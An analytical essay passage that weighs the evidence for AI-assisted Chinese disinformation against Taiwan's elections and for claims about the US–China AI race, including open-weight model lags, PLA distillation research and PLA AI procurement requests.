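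At the same summit, Avril Haines, then US director of national intelligence, warned that cheap commercial tools could bring new actors into the field, including small states and non-state groups. The RAND paper suggests one limit on this, the expense of training a leading model, which was reportedly $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. But adapting an existing model was cheap, so a small group could run a campaign with someone else's.

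Taiwan has since added other defenses. RNZ (2025) described an effort that extends to temples and community halls. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) reports that, for the 2026 local elections, prosecutors set up a task force on deepfakes and the digital ministry planned a reporting network. A 2022 draft law on online platforms never reached the legislature because of concerns about free speech. Jao mainly criticizes the official measures for focusing on fake content and neglecting coordination among the accounts that spread it. This weakness grows as AI improves, because a well-written post may look genuine by itself, while the timing of many posts still reveals the network.

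### The 2024 election and the GoLaxy documents

RAND correctly identified Taiwan as a target. Before the January 2024 vote, a large network of fake accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party used AI-generated news anchors to promote "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", an attack on Taiwan's outgoing president. Jao cites research on the campaign by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Google, including a finding that it had "practically no engagement from organic users". Microsoft later reported on Chinese-linked campaigns aimed at voters in Taiwan and elsewhere. *China Is Targeting U.S. Voters and Taiwan With AI-Powered Disinformation* describes the findings as among the first to tie generative AI directly to a covert state campaign against foreign voters.

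The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing opposes, kept the presidency. The Diplomat's *In a Crisis, Could China Coerce Taiwan Through Cyberspace?* (2024) counts this as a failure of Chinese influence operations.

The methods differed somewhat from RAND's forecast. Marcellino and colleagues worried most about large numbers of believable personas, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan*, which summarizes studies by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, describes a shift from text to AI-made video and more effort to amplify stories already circulating in Taiwan. A rumor that the United States would take over Taiwan's semiconductor production and then abandon the island started in Taiwan, and media groups linked to the Communist Party exaggerated it. Repeating a local rumor takes much less cultural knowledge than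 inventing one, so China had an easier way around the problem that RAND expected language models to solve. Still, good text personas are hard to detect, and researchers may have missed some.

In February 2024, a few weeks after the vote, Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified that other Chinese state actors had begun using generative AI for influence operations. He had "no direct evidence" that the PLA had done so.

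In 2025, Vanderbilt University obtained leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that provide better evidence of planning. GoLaxy analyzes social media for businesses and the Chinese government. Its "Smart Propaganda System" collects information on individual users, follows political events and, by the company's account, produces targeted content in real time. The system closely resembles what Li proposed in 2019. In December 2023, a month before the election, GoLaxy recommended messages that it or other companies could use to exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion.

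A recommendation does not prove that anyone sent the messages, let alone that voters believed them. GoLaxy also claimed to have "already produced certain political effects", but it was promoting its own product, as Ziyan did in its drone brochures.

### More content in 2026

The clearest trace of AI-written text aimed at Taiwan comes from a post on a Chinese content farm, a website that mass-produces low-quality articles. The post mistakenly included part of the instructions for an AI model, which were to write a version for Taiwanese readers in traditional characters and no more than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and a team that included RAND found it in the post's editing history. It shows that somebody used AI to write for Taiwan, but not who ordered the post or how many people read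 it.

People still do some of this work. In March 2026, Meta reported removing a network from China that posed as Taiwanese users and spent $15,000 on advertising. Jao thinks people coordinated it by hand. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (2023) wrote in *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* that an earlier, larger Chinese network also seemed to be human-run and had "marginal real-world results".

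Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed information from China in the first nine months of 2026, up about 48% from a year earlier (Lee, 2026, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*). The bureau said China was increasingly using AI to influence voters. Beijing has previously denied spreading disinformation or interfering in Taiwan's elections.

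These figures measure the volume of content, regardless of how many people saw it, and the total can rise because the bureau searches harder or applies the word "disputed" more broadly. The origin of content is also hard to establish. In *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026), a senior police official says that perpetrators hide their locations with virtual private networks. By November 16 the police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation, and 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, had gone to judicial authorities for further investigation.

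Chew also quotes Chen Fang-yu, a political scientist, on sports and film fan pages that appear about six months before an election and later slip in political messages. This closely resembles Base 311's advice from 2018, but the trick is fairly obvious, and a Taiwanese campaign could use it without help from China.

### Evidence about opinions

Doublethink Lab's telephone survey comes closer to measuring an effect. Supporters of Taiwan's two main opposition parties agreed more with rumors linked to China than DPP supporters did. So did people who got their information from influencers and fan pages, which Chinese campaigns target heavily. But people who already distrust the DPP may choose those sources because they agree with them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute accepts that the survey cannot establish cause. It also notes that the lab and Puma Shen, a prominent expert on Chinese disinformation,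 have ties to the DPP. Shen was the party's 2026 candidate for mayor of Taipei.

The local elections on November 28, 2026 do not show whether Chinese content changed public opinion in Taiwan. The DPP lost Taipei but declared victory in nine of Taiwan's 22 cities and counties, according to Wu in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*. The Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Правляча партія Тайваню здобула найкращий результат за десятиліття* (2026) put the number at ten, double the party's total four years earlier. The Kuomintang, which favors closer links with Beijing, failed to hold a bellwether municipality, according to The Irish Times' *Do elections in Taiwan have broader implications for relations with China?* (2026). A large rise in Chinese content did not prevent DPP gains, but nobody knows how the party would have done without it, and local elections depend on many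 other things.

Votes may also be the wrong way to measure China's influence. Defense One's *China's effort to take over Taiwan without firing a shot* (May 2024), whose authorship is also unconfirmed, describes a report by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. According to the report, China wanted not only to help its preferred candidate but also to make Taiwan's government look corrupt or incompetent, so that people would lose faith in it. The experts Chew interviewed likewise thought disinformation could erode trust in democracy without changing how people vote. Jao adds that when fakes are common, people may stop believing genuine evidence too.

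This is plausible, but it makes failure harder to recognize, since a campaign could be succeeding even if the candidates it favors lose every election. Researchers could test the idea by tracking what the same people see online over several years and whether their trust in government falls afterwards.

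## The US–China AI race and the officials who describe it

At a security conference in November 2017, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said of China's progress in AI, "By 2020, they will have caught up." He predicted that China would be "better than us" by 2025 and would "dominate the industries" by 2030. Tucker (2017) reported the remarks the same day in *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*.

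Schmidt told Paul Scharre of CNAS that he disliked the term "arms race" for the rivalry, partly because he thought defining AI as a weapon was too narrow or simply wrong. AI can make a company or an economy more effective, as well as an army. But he also used a military image when he complained that America was "fighting this conflict with one hand behind our back".

Schmidt wanted the government to fund basic research, and he criticized the Trump administration for proposing to cut it. The administration's 2018 budget request reduced funding for basic science and research by $4.3 billion, about 13% compared with 2016, though it added $117 million for such research at the Pentagon. Schmidt also criticized the travel ban and other limits on immigration, because some of the best people in AI came from countries such as Iran. "I want them working for Alphabet and Google", he said, so the immigration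 policy he recommended would also have helped his company.

### Beijing's targets and Schmidt's forecast

Defense One gives Schmidt's three dates right after a sentence about the national AI plan that China had published that July. The plan set targets for the same years: to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Schmidt was therefore mostly summarizing Beijing's goals, though "better than us" goes further than the plan's 2025 target.

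Schmidt also made his own forecast, assuming that the US lead would last another five years and that China would then "catch up extremely quickly". If so, the United States would still have been ahead in late 2022, so China could not have caught up in 2020. The two statements fit together better for 2025, since a country catching up very fast from 2022 might be ahead three years later. That gives the headline some support, but Schmidt's own forecast has no date for China taking the lead, and the headline presents a government's target as his prediction. As with the "killer robots" of 2019, an editor may have written it.

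Schmidt also did not say what China would be better at. A country can have weaker AI models than its rival and still make better military use of AI, so testing his prediction for 2025 requires more than one measure.

### A gap of months between models

Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. The best American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the company that made them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between the two by taking an open model's score on a common index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it.

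On December 3, 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index. Claude Fable 5.1, from the US company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor led the index with 368. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights became public on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The most useful figure for 2025 is the 130-day lag of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 when it came out that January.

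These numbers compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between the two countries only if no closed Chinese model is better than Kimi. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, also Chinese, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

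On this evidence, China had not overtaken the United States in AI models by 2025 or by December 2026, but it was close behind. It led in open-weight models, where the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed China's Kimi by about three months.

In June 2025, Schmidt also described a close race. He warned a Washington audience about a hypothetical rival only about six months behind the United States, according to Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*. He did not offer this as an estimate of China's position, but the warning suggests he did not think China was already ahead.

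The country with the better models also has difficulty keeping rivals from benefiting from them. In the Reuters article *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them first analyzed by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization. They describe distillation, in which researchers train a small model on the answers of a stronger one. For example, a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks.

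GPT-3.5 was already an old model when that paper appeared in 2025. The case therefore suggests that some military tools do not need the latest American systems, so a three-month lag at the frontier may hardly matter for them. It does not show that the PLA can use those systems. The papers describe research, and few readers outside the PLA can know how much of it reached working units. Beijing has rejected US complaints about distillation as AI "hegemonism" and says that American companies do similar things. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, denies that it built Kimi K3 through distillation.

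### What the PLA tries to buy

Purchasing records are more direct evidence of what the military wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (notices inviting companies to bid for work) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick these requests out of a larger collection, then read many of them by hand to see what the PLA wanted for command, intelligence and targeting.

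The PLA asked for AI in every domain, and many requests seemed aimed at American strengths. It wanted help finding submarines from sonar data, tracking ships and working out satellite orbits. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most targeting requests concerned finding, locating and tracking targets, the early steps of the kill chain.

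Another request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and replace faces in videos. This is evidence that the PLA wanted to make AI propaganda, but not that it received or used such a system.

Most budgets were small, and deadlines were often only three to six months. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think that the PLA was running many cheap experiments and looking for suppliers outside the traditional defense industry. But many notices required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which partly undermines that search. Still, the PLA asked for models from DeepSeek, which only started in 2023, and for advanced chips designed by the US companies Nvidia and AMD.

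The total of 9,000 is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers counted anything that might support AI, including data collection and some hardware. Many notices were too vague to sort by type, so the researchers did not break the total down. They also could not see classified purchases. The notices are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check the quotations.

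A request does not always lead to a working system, and the researchers do not know which products the PLA adopted. They also did not collect comparable American requests, so their count cannot show which country is ahead in purchasing. They conclude that a US lead in the most advanced models does not guarantee that the US military will deploy AI better than the PLA.

### Two assessments of military use

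In April 2026, analysts quoted in Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* said that China was choosing its military uses of AI carefully and did not expect to match the United States soon. Sophie Wushuang Yi, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said the academic literature was "frank that China cannot currently close the overall gap" in military AI. A possible exception is AI for drone swarms, where one analyst in Taiwan thought China might already lead, according to the article's summary. The televised Chinese tests are not enough to confirm that.

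The United States also has recent experience using AI in war. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Defense News that American and Israeli forces were using it in the Iran war to identify targets and plan missions. The PLA has no comparable experience, though Davis saw no reason it would not learn from how those forces used AI.

Eight months later, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, sounded much more worried. *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) reported his remarks at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of defense officials and companies. Rounds said China was creating its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American project to link sensors and weapons across the armed forces. He said the integration of AI had gone "at a lot faster pace than we could have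 imagined" in the past year.

Yi and Rounds could both be right, because Yi was describing the overall gap and Rounds was describing how quickly one part of China's military was improving. Rounds's claim also fits the PLA's many requests for help in tracking ships, but Trevithick's report contains no figures or examples from him to support it. His view is worth reporting because he presumably sees intelligence that the public does not, but readers can't test it for the same reason.

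Horacio Rozanski, head of the defense contractor Booz Allen, argued on the same panel that advanced Nvidia chips "can be used in weapon systems" and that anyone adding AI to a targeting network would want them. His claim is plausible, and the PLA's requests for such chips support it. But Rozanski's company specializes in military AI and intelligence, so he has a commercial interest in how seriously Washington takes the threat. Booz Allen also wrote the 2024 report on Taiwan that Defense One covered.

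### Tucker's criticism of the Trump strategy

Tucker reports what officials say, but he also gives his own views on policy. On August 19, 2026, he assessed the Trump administration's new technology strategy in *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military* (Tucker, 2026). According to the article's summary, the strategy has "key provisions to encourage innovation" but also "a glaring omission".

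Tucker called the omission of open-weight AI from the White House tech strategy's critical list a huge oversight, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, which credits the argument to him at Nextgov, a sister publication of Defense One. By that article's account, he argued that the strategy favored a few well-connected companies and their energy-intensive approach over cheaper alternatives that researchers increasingly prefer.

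The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists AI and autonomy, undersea warfare, and space as its three battlefield priorities. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026) notes that the strategy calls for "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI. That goal is modest for a country supposedly racing for dominance, but perhaps realistic, since the best Chinese models are a few months behind.

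The Next Web confirmed that the strategy's 24 pages never mention open weights, although they do mention brain-computer interfaces and digital assets. It was less sure that the omission was deliberate. The strategy describes its lists of subfields as illustrative and promises more detailed plans for each technology, so the AI plan could still mention open models.

Tucker also cited Michael Schiffer of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, who had argued that export controls can no longer decide who leads in AI. Schiffer wrote that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. His essay appeared a day before reports of the strategy and does not mention it. The essay supports Tucker's view that open models matter, as Raschka's figures do, but it is not evidence that the White House chose to favor particular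 companies. Downloads also measure a model's popularity rather than its capability.

Two weeks earlier, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) had reported lawmakers' criticism of the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Both articles included objections to official policy, as had Tucker's 2017 reporting of Schmidt's complaints about research cuts.

Defense One's coverage of Replicator is closer to an official announcement. Replicator was a Pentagon program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones quickly to counter China's larger forces. The summary of *First Replicator drones already in Indo-Pacific, DOD says* quotes the deputy defense secretary on a first for "warfighter-centric innovation". Tucker's authorship of the article is unconfirmed. The headline properly attributes the claim to the Defense Department, but the arrival of some drones is weak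 evidence that the program could match China in numbers or that the drones could work together.

### Schmidt's role and the great-power frame

Two of Tucker's conference reports are connected to Schmidt. He is the only person quoted in the 2017 article. In 2019 Esper gave his speech about exported drones to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt led from 2018 to 2021, according to Goldman. Schmidt then co-founded a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that he chairs and mostly funds. This group may have hosted the 2023 Washington summit where Audrey Tang spoke about Taiwan's fact-checkers, but this is unconfirmed.

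Organizers of such events choose the speakers and the subject, so a reporter who often works from them will mostly meet people who already accept great-power competition, the view that US defense planning should center on rivalry with China and Russia. This does not mean that Schmidt shaped what Esper said, and a defense secretary's speech on China would be news anywhere.

Some of the officials who describe the race also stand to gain from it. Goldman describes "soft lobbying" throughout the nonprofit's 2025 expo, where defense companies showed their products and protesters chanted during Schmidt's speech. Schmidt said that many of the American companies that wanted to build defensive drone swarms were at the show, and that he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to their industry. In his 2017 article, Tucker was fairly open about Schmidt's position at the time, identifying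 him as Google's leader and as chair of a Pentagon advisory board that had approved 11 recommendations on how the military buys and operates weapons.

There is a good case for reporting what such people think, since they influence budgets and policy even when they are wrong, and published forecasts can later be compared with events. Reporting also tracks changes in official views, which helps readers avoid misjudging the government's position from a single document. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told DefenseScoop (2026) that the national defense strategies of 2018 and 2022 treated emerging technologies as the cornerstone of American military dominance. The 2026 strategy mentioned AI once, "for factories, not warfighting". But in June Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported, and by August AI was a White House priority for the battlefield.

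Critics worry about what this kind of coverage leaves out. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that few safeguards ensure the Pentagon properly accounts for the costs and risks of AI warfare. It says the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing danger to civilians. An article about which country is ahead has no obvious place for these problems, and if its main sources are officials and contractors, perhaps nobody quoted will raise them.

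In his 2017 interview, Schmidt asked mainly for basic research and a more open immigration policy, so the charge that he simply wanted more defense spending fits his 2025 speech better. Defense spending and research funding are separate goals, as the 2027 budget request shows. It would raise defense spending to nearly $1.5 trillion but cut federal research and development, according to The Cipher Brief.

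Tucker's 2017 article also quotes no Chinese researchers or officials, although it is about China's plans. A Chinese researcher could have explained which of the plan's targets were realistic, as Yi did for military AI in 2026. Including Beijing's complaint about "hegemonism" would at least let American readers know that China sees US policy as an attempt to hold it back, though the complaint is a political reply and no more neutral than Schmidt's view.

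Scharre, who interviewed Schmidt in 2017, now describes the rivalry as an "adoption competition". In an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he disputed the idea of an arms race in spending, because AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defense budget. In his view, getting a technology first, or even having the best version, matters less than working out how to use it, as militaries had to do with tanks and airplanes.

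The budget figure is weaker support than it seems, because private companies pay for much of AI development and software can change how a weapon works at a small fraction of the weapon's cost. The argument about use is stronger, and it is consistent with the CSET researchers' warning that better models do not guarantee better deployment. Reporters following that argument would also look for different evidence, such as whether units train with a system, whether commanders trust it and how often it fails.

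Scharre does fear one kind of arms race, a race for speed. If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel forced to do the same, even if its commanders would prefer to keep control.
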